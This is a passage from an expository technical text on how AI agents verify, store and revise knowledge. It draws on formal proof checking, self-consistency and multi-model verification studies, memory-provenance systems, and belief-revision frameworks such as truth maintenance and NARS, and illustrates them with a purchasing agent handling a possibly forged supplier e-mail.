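Proof checking can also correct what experts already believe. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, the structures that mathematicians use to describe symmetry. Roughly 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom, 2026) describes how Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents to rewrite the proof in Lean. The work took 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines. Most of the errors they found in the published work were minor, but the Lean proof has 34 noteworthy departures from it. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that one published argument had a problem and that the new proof uses a different argument.

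Once a theorem is in a checked library, later proofs can use it without repeating the work. The theorem will always follow from its definitions and axioms, so an agent that stores theorems has a much easier task than one that stores suppliers' terms, which may change.

The guarantee doesn't cover whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena gives a short Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would soon notice this mistake because no proof could pass. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous. If it applied only when n was both above 3 and below 2, which no number can be, it would be easy to prove, but the proof would have no bearing on Fermat's problem.

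The meaning of the classification statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. In November 2026, Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases on the list. According to Xena, the best evidence that the statement is right is its proof, since a mistake in the list would probably make the theorem false. This is a good argument that no group is missing, but a weaker one that no definition is too broad, because a longer list is easier to prove complete.

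An agent can also mistake what a checked proof proves. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. Xena reports that in around 38 of these, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but an agent that saved every paper with Lean code as "verified" would have stored about 38 unchecked main theorems.

A library can also be correct without being useful. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) describe a company that used AI to formalise a result about packing spheres. The mathematicians already working on it found it easier to discard the company's code and start again than to clean it up. Avigad and colleagues argue that formal mathematics is valuable for what people can do with it, including finding better concepts and new connections.

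With proof checking, agents can decide which new results to admit, but they still have to unify those results. Two agents may define the same idea in different ways, and a theorem about one version won't help with the other until somebody proves that the two definitions agree. Some newer projects aim for shared libraries from the start. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* presents 16 million lines of algebraic geometry that researchers and AI agents can import into new proofs. Tau Ceti is another library meant for reuse. AI systems write most of it, but people decide what it should cover.

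### Knowledge that resists testing

Most of what a purchasing agent needs to know can't be proved, and often can't be tested quickly either. If a manufacturer says that its chairs last ten years, the agent will have ordered chairs many times before it finds out whether this is true. A machine that presses on the seat 100,000 times produces a result within days, but it tests only one kind of wear, and real chairs also stand in sunlight and get dragged across floors.

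It takes many observations to show that an event is rare. If 3,000 deliveries arrive without a dangerous electrical fault, the agent can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. It would need 300,000 deliveries without such a fault to be equally confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. At 50 deliveries a day, that would take more than 16 years, and the products would have changed long before then.

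Some tests do harm. The agent could leave an invoice unpaid to find out what happens, or delete the order database to check that the backups work. Sometimes it can experiment on a copy instead. It can practise recovery on a copy of the database, but a simulated supplier will react to a late payment the way its programmer assumed a real supplier would.

The agent can learn other facts only from what people say or write. Sutton's examples of knowledge that people enter into databases include a meeting with John at 3:30 and Springfield being the capital of Illinois. The agent can test the first by going to the meeting. It can't test the second in a comparable way, because a city's legal status depends on what people declare in speech or writing.

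The supplier's return limit lies between the two. The agent could send a chair back on day 20, but a refusal might be a clerk's mistake, and an acceptance might be a favour to a good customer. The agent would also have to give up a chair for each test. For most claims of this kind, the agent can more easily compare the e-mail with the contract, the supplier's website and its other beliefs.

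## Checking new knowledge against what the agent already believes

When the purchasing agent can't test the supplier's e-mail, it can check whether the message fits what it already knows. This check takes little work and applies to any claim. *Autolearn* (Choi, 2026) argues that it may be the only check available for the newest discoveries, because no outside authority has confirmed them yet. But the agent's beliefs help least with the information it most needs, which is what it doesn't yet know. A real change to the return limit and a forged one both contradict the 30 days the agent has stored, so they look equally strange.

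### How Autolearn checks what it reads

Autolearn lets a language model train itself on documents without outside supervision. It has three stages:

1. Flagging. The program averages the surprisal of the tokens in each passage. It flags passages above a threshold, which it sets using material the model already knows.
2. Questioning. The model writes questions and answers about each flagged passage, with more questions for more surprising ones. It asks about background facts, about whether each claimed cause could have its claimed effect, and about whether the consequences conflict with anything known. The same model then judges every answer. A failed question about a cause or a consequence ends the series.
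3. Training. The model trains on the questions and answers that passed, and the number that passed, k, adjusts the strength of the training.

The adjustment works through Adam's rescaling of each step by the recent size of the slope. A number called β₂ determines how far back "recent" reaches:

$$\beta_2 = 0.999 \cdot r^{k}$$

With r = 0.999 and no passed questions, the average covers about the last 1,000 steps. Ten passed questions shorten this to about 90 steps, which is meant to make the weights respond faster to well-checked material.

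Choi tested Autolearn on 60 passages about science. Twenty described facts the model knew, 20 described real discoveries made after its training data ended, and 20 were plausible falsehoods. Surprisal averaged 1.25 for the known passages and about 2.2 for the others, and the program flagged all 40 unfamiliar passages.

Surprisal could not separate the discoveries from the falsehoods. The effect size, which is the difference between the two groups' average surprisal divided by the typical spread within each group, was only 0.12. If both groups follow a bell curve, someone given one discovery and one falsehood and using only surprisal would pick the discovery about 53% of the time.

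The questions did no better. Of the 20 discoveries, 14 (70%) passed every question, as did 13 of the 19 falsehoods (68%) that remained after Choi excluded one that overlapped with a known passage. Passing every question therefore multiplies the odds that a passage is true by only 1.02, which would raise a 50% chance to 50.6%. All 39 passages passed at least one question, so all contributed to the training.

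The verdicts also varied between runs. One discovery passed one of two questions in one run and all 18 in another. Choi attributes the weak results to the model often answering from general knowledge instead of testing the specific claim. A false conclusion built from correct steps is even harder to catch, because each step passes.

### Where Autolearn's benefit came from

Autolearn helped the model learn, but the graded trust contributed little. Choi compared training on the raw passages, training on the questions and answers with ordinary Adam, and the full method. The model then answered each of 21 questions about the discoveries 50 times. It was right 26.9% of the time before training, 29.3% after training on the raw passages, and 31.1% after training on the questions and answers, with or without the graded trust.

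Success rates on some questions changed more than these averages, in both directions. The model's success rate on a question about a graphene material rose from 6% to 54% with ungraded questions and answers, versus 28% with the raw text. On a question about keratin, it fell from 100% to 68%.

The question format also reduced learning by rote. Choi measured this by comparing each passage with a paraphrase that states the same facts in different words:

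$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{perplexity of the paraphrase}}{\text{perplexity of the original}}$$

Perplexity, another way to express average surprisal, is low when the model predicts the text well. A model that memorises exact wording gets better at predicting the original but not the paraphrase, so the perplexity gap between them grows. The gap was 2.204 before training and 2.194 at best after training on raw text. After training on questions and answers, it was 2.10, again with or without the graded trust.

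Choi expects the grading to matter in larger experiments, but it would still need a signal that better separates discoveries from falsehoods. The discoveries passed 82% of their questions on average, and the falsehoods passed 79%.

After training, four of the 20 discoveries were no longer surprising enough for the program to flag. Choi considers this an advantage because the system stops training on what it has learned. But if the model absorbed a falsehood, that would presumably become unsurprising too, and the agent would stop checking it.

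### Asking the same model several times

*ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) starts from the narrower question of whether the text an agent has just read supports the note it is about to save. For example, an agent might read that Alice graduated in 2012 but write 2015 in its note. The wrong note is just as new and relevant as the right one would be, so a filter that selects useful notes won't catch the mistake.

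ConsistencyGate has a language model rate the support for the note K times, from 0 to 1. It saves the note if the average reaches a threshold τ:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} s_i \ge \tau$$

The recommended settings are five ratings and a threshold of 0.7. In the tests, half of all candidate notes contained an error, so an agent that saved everything would have errors in half of its stored notes. These are the results with Qwen2.5-32B as the verifier. The last column is calculated from the other two.

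| Source of the notes | Wrong notes in the store | Correct notes admitted | Wrong notes admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short invented texts | 1.2% | 100% | 1% |
| Chats about personal details | 36.7% | 93% | 54% |
| Long conversations | 34.1% | 58% | 30% |

The gate works very well when a short text states the fact explicitly, but it rejects many correct notes from long conversations because their evidence is only implied or is scattered over many messages. The two conversation tests were small, with 41 and 50 pairs of correct and wrong notes. They were also easier than real use in one respect, because Zhang and Li had put the correct facts into memory before the wrong versions arrived. The verifier still admitted a third to a half of the wrong notes, even though they conflicted with facts already in memory.

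Asking for ten ratings instead of one only reduced the share of wrong notes from 6.9% to 5.6% on the invented texts. Using a better verifier made more difference. With Llama-3.3-70B as the verifier, 19.0% of the notes in the store built from long conversations were wrong, and the gate admitted 68% of the correct notes.

Averaging a model's scores reduces random variation but not steady bias. If a model tends to give a wrong note a score of 0.8, the average of 100 scores will be close to 0.8, and the note will pass. Zhang and Li acknowledge that consistency is only a proxy for correctness.

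### When a model agrees with itself

The same problem affects a common method that has a model answer a question many times and keeps the most frequent answer. If the model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, taking more samples makes the result worse. The majority answer is wrong 68% of the time with five samples and about 93% of the time with 51.

Strong agreement on wrong answers is common. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) audited 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions. In one set of results on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the model's answers agreed strongly in 77% of cases, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those.

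In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked how much of this agreement comes from a model's stable preference for a particular wrong answer. They estimated the preference from some runs, then simulated independent answers to see how much agreement it would produce in another run. For GPT-4.1, the preference accounted for 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA Diamond and 59% to 78% on AIME, a mathematics competition without multiple-choice options. For five open-weight models, it accounted for nearly all of the agreement.

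Agreement can still be strong evidence if a model's errors are spread over many answers. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) gives an exact condition. If the most common wrong answer never gets more than a fraction 1/L of the probability that goes to wrong answers, then with enough samples, agreement above 1/L proves that the leading answer is right. If errors always split evenly between two answers, L is 2 and agreement above 50% is enough. If all errors fall on one answer, L is 1 and no level of agreement is enough. In the paper's measurements, the median L was between 1.33 and 1.50, depending on the model. This corresponds to thresholds of 67% to 75%, and half the errors would require a higher threshold.

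### When different models agree

Choi suggests using several models to catch the falsehoods that one model misses. This works to the extent that the models make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

$$\text{shared errors} = ab + \rho\,\sqrt{ab\,(1-a)(1-b)}$$

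Here a and b are the shares of false claims that the first and second models accept, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose the first model accepts 10% of false claims and the second accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.5% of them. If the first model accepts every false claim that the second accepts, both accept 5%, and the first model adds no protection.

To reduce shared errors, choosing accurate models matters more than choosing models from different developers. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families by reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one reading method, the correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 between them, a difference that would reduce shared errors in the example from 2.9% to 2.2%. In the actual data, models from the same family jointly accepted 9.8% of false claims and models from different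 families 8.9%. With another method, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%, so mixing families made no clear difference. The share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs.

Larger panels have the same weakness. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. The number of independent votes that a panel of k models is worth is

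$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\varphi}$$

where φ̄ is the average correlation between two models' errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Even an endless supply of similar models would be worth only 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine equally accurate but independent models would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But models also share errors on legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%.

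Contradictions reveal some shared errors even when no one knows the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. Once corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, this test caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted in their text output. The test can't catch a mistake that the models make consistently. If both models believe the forged e-mail, both will accept the claim that the supplier refuses returns on day 20 and reject the claim that it allows them.

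### When agents share a source

Several agents can also agree because they have read the same thing. In *When Not to Write Memory*, a July 2026 study of agents' work records, Qi, Xu and Li point out that when five agents repeat a claim, they may have each found it independently or all copied the same outdated note.

Five independent reports support a claim much more strongly than five copies of one report. Suppose a report is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false, and the claim starts with even odds. One report raises the claim's probability to 80%, and four more copies of it leave the probability unchanged. Five independent reports multiply the odds by 4⁵ = 1,024, which raises the probability to 99.9%.

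The study's system, GovMem, groups reports of a claim by origin, looks for evidence against the claim, and checks where it applies. It then stores the claim, rejects it or sends it to a person. In a simulation, 59.7% of the claims stored by a rule that counted repetitions were false, compared with 4.0% for GovMem. GovMem still stored 96% of the valid claims and sent 15% of all candidates to a person. The simulation favours GovMem because it deliberately includes the kinds of dependence between reports that GovMem looks for.

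The origin of the evidence mattered a lot in real records from the team's own projects. People judged 7 of the 46 candidate memories with independent support unsafe to store automatically, compared with 31 of the 37 whose support was copied, shared, untrustworthy or of unknown origin.

GovMem was less useful on the full set of 120 candidates from these projects. Only 3.2% of the memories it stored were unsafe, but it sent 69% of the candidates to a person and directly stored only 45% of the good ones. A simpler rule, which sent every candidate without independent support to a person, had almost the same error rate but stored 88% of the good memories and needed a person for 49% of the candidates.

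Qi and colleagues also selected 133 memories from outside coding agents as difficult or important cases and had people judge them. The reviewers judged none safe to store automatically, and they rejected all 11 that an automatic check had marked as verified. The supposed proof was usually a standard message from a testing program, a warning or a list of files, and was unrelated to whether the memory was true.

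### DerivAudit: memories the history does not support

Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, studied memories that language models had written from long conversations, with no errors planted by the researchers. Their method, DerivAudit, checks each memory against the passages the model cited and up to 12 others retrieved from the earlier conversation by keyword search. They labelled 391 memories with the help of two independent model assessments and a third step to settle disagreements. People who reviewed a sample agreed with 96% of the labels. The cited and retrieved passages supported 313 memories but not the other 78 (19.9%), although the search may have missed some evidence.

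One unsupported memory concerned Sharon Brown, who hoped to set up a sports academy and had supportive friends. In the stored version, she was actively building the academy with her friends' support. The conversation contains something similar to each part of this memory but doesn't establish all of it.

The team then asked three language models to decide which memories to admit. In the simplest setting, each model saw only the passages that the memory's writer had cited. Qwen3-30B admitted 90.4% of the supported memories and 84.6% of the unsupported ones.

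The effect on the store is easy to calculate. Let u be the share of candidates that are unsupported, f the share of those that the gate admits, and v the share of supported candidates that it admits. After the gate, the unsupported share of the store is

$$u' = \frac{u f}{u f + (1-u)\,v}$$

Qwen admitted 66 unsupported and 283 supported memories, so u′ is 66 ÷ 349, or 18.9%. The gate removed 12 unsupported memories but also 30 supported ones, so it lowered the unsupported share by only one percentage point.

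The formula has a simpler form in terms of odds:

$$\frac{u'}{1-u'} = \frac{u}{1-u} \cdot \frac{f}{v}$$

Only the ratio f/v changes the quality of the store. A gate that admits 45% of the unsupported memories and 50% of the supported ones has almost the same effect on quality as one that admits 90% and 100%, but loses half of what the agent could have known. To reduce the unsupported share from 19.9% to 1% while keeping 90% of the supported memories, a gate could admit no more than about 3.6% of the unsupported ones. None of the verifiers came close:

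| Verifier and what it checked | Supported memories admitted | Unsupported memories admitted | Unsupported share of the store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, cited passages | 90.4% | 84.6% | 18.9% |
| Qwen, more of the history | 90.1% | 80.8% | 18.3% |
| Qwen, more history and each part of the claim | 90.7% | 76.9% | 17.4% |
| Gemma, cited passages | 83.7% | 66.7% | 16.6% |
| Gemma, more of the history | 97.1% | 76.9% | 16.5% |
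| Gemma, more history and each part of the claim | 93.9% | 59.0% | 13.5% |
| Llama, cited passages | 94.6% | 83.3% | 18.0% |
| Llama, more of the history | 97.4% | 89.7% | 18.7% |
| Llama, more history and each part of the claim | 97.4% | 88.5% | 18.4% |

Extra history can supply missing evidence, which was elsewhere in the conversation for about 60% of the memories that their own citations failed to support. But it also led Gemma and Llama to accept more unsupported memories. Liu and Zhao call this the distributed-evidence paradox. An agent often has to combine several passages to justify a memory, but several plausible passages also make a false combination more convincing. When Liu and Zhao replaced the plausible passages with irrelevant ones, acceptance of invalid memories fell from 65–88% to 0–10%.

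More detailed checking can also make verifiers reject supported memories. The team asked the verifiers to confirm four more details, all true, for each supported memory. Qwen still admitted 98.1% of the memories, but Gemma's rate fell from 93.3% to 2.6% and Llama's from 97.4% to 35.5%. If a verifier correctly confirms each true detail 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, a memory with ten details passes every check only about 60% of the time.

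Both errors cause failures later. When a question depended on a memory, a distorted version raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points, and a missing one raised it by 93 to nearly 100. Later rewriting can also undo a good decision about what to admit. Models that repeatedly rewrote their memories often changed when something had happened, or recorded a plan as something that had already happened. By the fourth round, Gemma had made timing errors in 69.7% of the memories, up from 8.4% when it first wrote them.

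### Support in the record and truth in the world

ConsistencyGate and DerivAudit test whether a memory follows from what the agent has read, not whether it is true. If the purchasing agent reads a forged e-mail and notes "Returns within 14 days", the note is supported by the e-mail but false. An unsupported note can also be true, for example if the agent writes "Returns within 21 days" by mistake and the supplier happens to have just adopted that limit. The 18.9% in Qwen's store is therefore not an estimate of how many of its memories are false.

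Autolearn checks whether a claim is plausible in the world by comparing it with the model's existing beliefs. If an e-mail announces a new limit, this check might reject a genuine change because it contradicts the old limit. A check against the text would have the opposite problem, since it would accept a careful forgery.

An agent can also judge a claim by its source. *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence* (Zahn and Chana, 2026) scores each item by its source's reputation and reliability and by how new the content is. Items that score too low go into an archive, so the agent can recover any it misjudged. In a test with 10 correct facts and 40 false or outdated ones, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 100% of questions correctly with this filter and 13.3% without it.

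The result depends heavily on the test's design. All the correct facts came from reputable sources and all the others from disreputable ones, so a source's reputation revealed whether a fact was correct. A forged e-mail that appears to come from a trusted supplier would pass this filter, while the filter might archive a correct warning from an unknown customer. The filter helped less on data from Wikipedia, where accuracy rose from 85.2% to 98.1%. Accuracy there still reached 96.4% without source information, so reputation isn't the only useful signal.

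### Recognising a fact and recalling it

The case for self-checking assumes that a model can judge an answer better than it can produce one. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) tested this for factual knowledge in *The Future of Facts*. They taught eight models from four families invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. Then they compared how well the models could state each fact with how well they could accept the right answer and reject a wrong one.

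All the models learned to recognise the facts before they could state them. When the team then trained the models on unrelated facts, their ability to state the original facts collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and settled at a higher level. This fits the earlier finding by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues that a model trained to write wrong answers still gave higher probabilities to the right ones.

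The same gap appears in commercial models. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 was right about 50% of the time. When shown proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones. If two people propose different scores and one is right, the model will accept only the right one in 70% of cases (0.80 × 0.88), only the wrong one in 2.4%, both in about 10%, and neither in about 18%. This improves on asking for the score directly. Letting the model reason for longer did not close the gap.

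The result most troubling for a learner whose knowledge has to change came from training the models on new answers to facts they had already learned. The models gave the new answers but often accepted the old ones too when asked about them, which Davidson and colleagues call a "multi-verse" state. A purchasing model in this state would answer "14 days" when asked for the limit, but would also agree that the limit is 30 days. If somebody sent it last year's terms, its self-check would not flag the outdated limit.

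Commercial models show signs of this too. They were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same chart position a week earlier or later than they were at rejecting another song from the top ten. The training data in the main experiment never stated that an old answer had become false. Such statements might help, but ordinary news about a change often omits them too.

The advantage of recognition is also limited for new knowledge. A model recognises a fact because the fact, or something close to it, was in its training data. Davidson and colleagues found that models with too little data about a subject could neither state the facts nor check them. A model reading about a discovery for the first time is in the same situation, which helps to explain Autolearn's results.

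Checking a chain of reasoning is different because the evidence is in the steps themselves, so the model doesn't need to have seen the conclusion before. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a solution as a sequence of steps from the starting point to the conclusion. To find one, a model has to choose the right step every time. With three options at each of ten steps, there are 59,049 possible sequences, but a finished sequence has only ten steps to check.

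### When self-checking helps

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested this difference with five small models. Each model answered multiple-choice questions and then estimated the probability that its answer was correct. Phalod measured how often a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. This measure is 0.5 for a useless signal and 1 for a perfect one.

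On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions that require reasoning, Qwen-7B scored 0.886 when it checked its own answers. Using the average log-probability of the answer's tokens as the confidence gave only 0.555. On TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions, self-checking raised Qwen-7B's score only from 0.593 to 0.667. It lowered TinyLlama's score from 0.562 to 0.363, so TinyLlama was more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

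Self-checking can catch a slip, such as a skipped step or a misread number, because the model is unlikely to make the same slip again. It rarely corrects a misconception, because the same belief affects the check. The two tests also differ in other ways, so they don't prove this explanation. The effect also varied between models. On TruthfulQA, the total log-probability of the answer often predicted correctness better than self-checking did, and it doesn't require asking the model a second question. Developers should compare self-checking with such simple measures before using it.

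The agent can reasonably rely on its own check that the note matches the supplier's e-mail and that 14 days after 1 March is 15 March. But its beliefs can't show whether the supplier sent the e-mail. A second model reading the same e-mail would probably agree with the first, and so would ten other agents with copies. The signed contract, or a call to the phone number printed in it, would provide evidence independent of the e-mail.

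## Revising a store of knowledge when evidence changes

Suppose the sales desk confirms that the return limit is now 14 days. The purchasing agent can add the new limit to its store, but the store still contains the old one and everything the agent derived from it. If the contract and the website both give 14 days, the agent should merge the two records into one entry with two sources. It has to replace the 30-day entry and withdraw the plan to inspect deliveries on day 25. It should eventually forget what it no longer needs, such as how long it waited on the phone.

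### Deciding what to give up

The standard theory of such changes comes from *On the Logic of Theory Change* (1985) by Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. They treat an agent's beliefs as a set K of statements, together with everything that follows from them. Expansion adds a statement, contraction removes one, and revision adds one while keeping the set free of contradictions. Revision combines the other two:

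$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p$$

To add a new claim p, the agent first gives up whatever implies that p is false, and then adds p. For example, it must give up "the limit is 30 days" before it adds "the limit is 14 days".

Deleting that one sentence may not be enough. Suppose the agent also believes that the supplier's website is up to date and that the website gives 30 days. Together these imply the old limit, so the agent has to give up one of them, and logic doesn't determine which. In the theory, the agent considers the largest sets of its beliefs that no longer imply the unwanted statement. A selection function picks the best of these sets, and the agent keeps the beliefs that all the selected sets share. The theory doesn't supply the ranking that determines which sets are best. An agent that is more confident that it read the website correctly than that the site is up to date would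 give up the belief that the site is up to date.

The theory also assumes that the new statement should be accepted, so the agent has to check it beforehand. Because the theory is designed to keep as many beliefs as possible, it can preserve beliefs that the agent no longer has reason to hold. Suppose the agent read a forged e-mail about the 14-day limit and concluded that the supplier was short of cash. When it learns that the e-mail was forged, it stops believing in the limit but can keep the conclusion about cash, because nothing contradicts that conclusion.

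### Keeping the reasons

Truth maintenance stores the reasons for each belief so that an agent can revise its beliefs when the evidence changes. Doyle introduced the method in *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979). Each belief is labelled "in" if the system accepts it and "out" if it doesn't. A reason can require some beliefs to be in and others to be out, which lets the agent use a default such as "the contract applies unless the supplier has changed it".

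| Belief | Reason | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contract gives 30 days | Contract on file | In | In |
| The supplier has changed the limit to 14 days | Confirmed notice | Out | In |
| The limit is 30 days | Contract in, change out | In | Out |
| The limit is 14 days | Change in | Out | In |
| Inspecting on day 25 is early enough | 30-day limit in | In | Out |
| Invoices are due within 30 days | Payment terms on file | In | In |

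When the notice arrives, the program follows the links and relabels only what depends on it. The invoice deadline contains the same number but stays in because its reason hasn't changed. The program keeps the beliefs that are out, so if the notice later proves to be forged, it can restore the old limit and the old inspection day without any new reasoning.

A belief can have several reasons, and the program keeps it as long as one of them holds. This makes it safe to merge duplicate beliefs. If a website and a contract both support a 14-day limit, the agent can keep that belief after losing the website as a source. The program must also prevent beliefs from supporting each other in a circle. For example, the agent shouldn't trust a note because it matches a summary that the agent wrote from the same note.

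Truth maintenance withdraws the inspection on day 25, but a separate planner has to choose a new day. It also uses only recorded links, so if nobody recorded that the schedule depends on the return limit, the schedule stays "in". The labels "in" and "out" don't suit evidence that comes in degrees, such as a supplier having accepted most late returns but not all.

### How NARS counts evidence

NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, was one of the two systems that the makers of the 2019 definition of cumulative learning offered as examples. It gives every belief two numbers. Wang (2010), in *Non-Axiomatic Logic (NAL) Specification*, defines them as

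$$f = \frac{w^+}{w}, \qquad c = \frac{w}{w + k}$$

The frequency f is the amount of positive evidence, w⁺, divided by all the evidence, w. The confidence c is w divided by w + k, the amount of evidence the system will have after k more observations. Confidence approaches 1 as evidence accumulates but never reaches it, so every belief stays open to revision.

Suppose the agent has returned goods to the supplier nine times between day 15 and day 30, and the supplier accepted them every time. With k = 1, the belief that the supplier accepts late returns has a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 9/10, or 0.9. Then the supplier refuses three late returns. NARS's revision rule adds the amounts of evidence:

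$$w^+ = w_1^+ + w_2^+, \qquad w = w_1 + w_2$$

The agent now has nine positive cases out of twelve, so the frequency is 0.75 and the confidence is 12/13, or 0.923. Confidence has gone up even though the evidence now conflicts, because confidence measures how much evidence there is and how little the next observation can change the frequency. One more result can only move the frequency to between 0.69 and 0.77.

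For decisions, NARS combines the two numbers into an expectation:

$$e = c\,(f - 0.5) + 0.5$$

| Evidence about late returns | Frequency | Confidence | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 accepted | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 9 accepted, 3 refused | 0.75 | 0.923 | 0.73 |
| 9 accepted, 9 refused | 0.5 | 0.947 | 0.5 |

If the refusals are clerks' mistakes, 0.73 is a reasonable estimate. But if the supplier has changed its policy, the true chance of acceptance is now zero, and the agent would need ten refusals in a row before it considered refusal more likely than acceptance. The revision rule averages over the periods before and after the change, so the correction takes longer the more experience the agent had with the old policy.

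Confidence also depends on the constant k. *Belief Revision in Probability Theory* (2013) sets k to 2, which lowers the confidence after nine acceptances to 0.82. In DriftNARS, a current version of the system that Brady (2026) describes in *DriftScript*, a statement entered without numbers gets a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9. If k is 1, one typed statement therefore weighs as much as nine observed returns.

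#### Evidence from different times

NARS can attach a time to a belief. An acceptance in January and a refusal in March then don't conflict, because they concern different moments. When the system uses evidence about time t₁ to judge time t₂, it multiplies the confidence by

$$d = 1 - \frac{|t_1 - t_2|}{|t - t_1| + |t - t_2|}$$

where t is the present. On day 200, evidence from day 100 about what the supplier would have done on day 120 keeps a factor of 1 − 20/180, or 0.89. For day 200 itself the factor is 1 − 100/100, which is zero. Taken literally, the formula gives a dated observation no weight at all for the present or the future.

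The agent therefore needs a general rule. NARS can remove the date from an observation, which lowers its confidence from c to c/(c + k), where k is a constant. An observation with a confidence of 0.9 then counts as nine-tenths of a case. But NARS pools the undated statements from before and after the change, so its estimate is again an average of the two periods.

A better solution is to split the belief by order date. For orders placed before 1 March, the agent has nine acceptances and an expectation of 0.95. For later orders, it has three refusals, which give a frequency of 0, a confidence of 0.75 and an expectation of 0.125. NARS can represent both beliefs, but its revision rule won't create them, so something else has to suggest that the order date matters.

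#### Evidence counted twice

Adding two bodies of evidence is correct only if they don't overlap. NARS numbers every incoming sentence and gives each belief a stamp that lists the numbers of the inputs behind it. In one of Brady's examples, the system learns that robins are birds and that birds are animals, each with a confidence of 0.9. It concludes that robins are animals, with a confidence of 0.81 and a stamp that lists both inputs. NARS doesn't pool two beliefs whose stamps share a number.

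In NARS, each belief carries a stamp listing the inputs it rests on, which stops the agent from counting a conclusion as fresh support for the sentence it came from. Stamps don't show whether separate inputs are copies of the same outside source. If five colleagues forward the same forged e-mail, NARS gives each message its own number and counts them as five pieces of evidence. Stamps also have a maximum length, so Wang accepts that the system may miss an overlap between beliefs that rest on many inputs.

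#### Conclusions that outlive their premises

Unlike truth maintenance systems, NARS does not automatically withdraw beliefs. According to Temple University's *NARS as an AGI*, the logic tolerates inconsistent knowledge, and both earlier versions of a belief remain valid after a revision. When asked a question, the system answers with the version that has the higher confidence.

This works for the return policy, because the revised belief has a confidence of 0.923 and the old one 0.9, but it fails for the inspection schedule. Suppose the agent also believes that if the supplier accepts late returns, inspecting on day 25 is early enough, and that this belief has a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9. NARS calculates the confidence of a conclusion by multiplying the frequencies and confidences of both premises. The original conclusion therefore has a confidence of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the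 updated one has 0.75 × 0.923 × 0.9 = 0.62. Their stamps overlap, so NARS can't pool them, and it picks the old conclusion because its confidence is higher. The agent would report the mixed evidence on returns correctly but keep inspecting on day 25, because it would still believe with a frequency of 1 that this is early enough.

A running system might no longer have the old conclusion by then, because Wang's specification leaves memory control to other documents. The formulas alone don't guarantee that a change reaches everything that depends on it.

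### How AERA tests and replaces its models

AERA, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture, stores knowledge as small models of cause and effect. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes each model as a pair of patterns. When the system observes the left pattern, it predicts the right one. When the right pattern is a goal, the system makes the left one a subgoal. The system can therefore use a model that links returning goods on day 20 to getting a refund both to predict a refund and to work out how to get one.

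Every prediction tests the model that made it. The model's reliability is

$$R = \frac{e^+}{e + 1}$$

where e⁺ is the number of correct predictions and e the number of all predictions. After nine successes the refund model has a reliability of 0.9, and after three failures it has 9/13, or 0.69. This equals NARS's frequency times its confidence when k is 1, so conflicting evidence lowers the score. AERA runs reliable models first, switches off those that fall below a threshold, and eventually deletes them.

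When a prediction fails, AERA adjusts this score and also searches its recent observations for a new model. If it only adjusted the score, it would average evidence from before and after a policy change, as NARS does. New models start with low reliability, so they have little influence until they have made successful predictions.

Nivel and colleagues illustrate the process with a system learning which buses go to Reykjavik University. It starts with a model in which any bus goes there. Two yellow buses on line 19 get there, but a yellow bus on line 14 and another on line 15 don't. The successful buses differ only in their number plates, so the system adds a condition that covers yellow buses on line 19 with any plate. It also forms a competing condition from the failures, which rules out yellow buses except those on line 19. Conditions that mention a particular plate later lose out because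 they perform poorly or the system seldom uses them.

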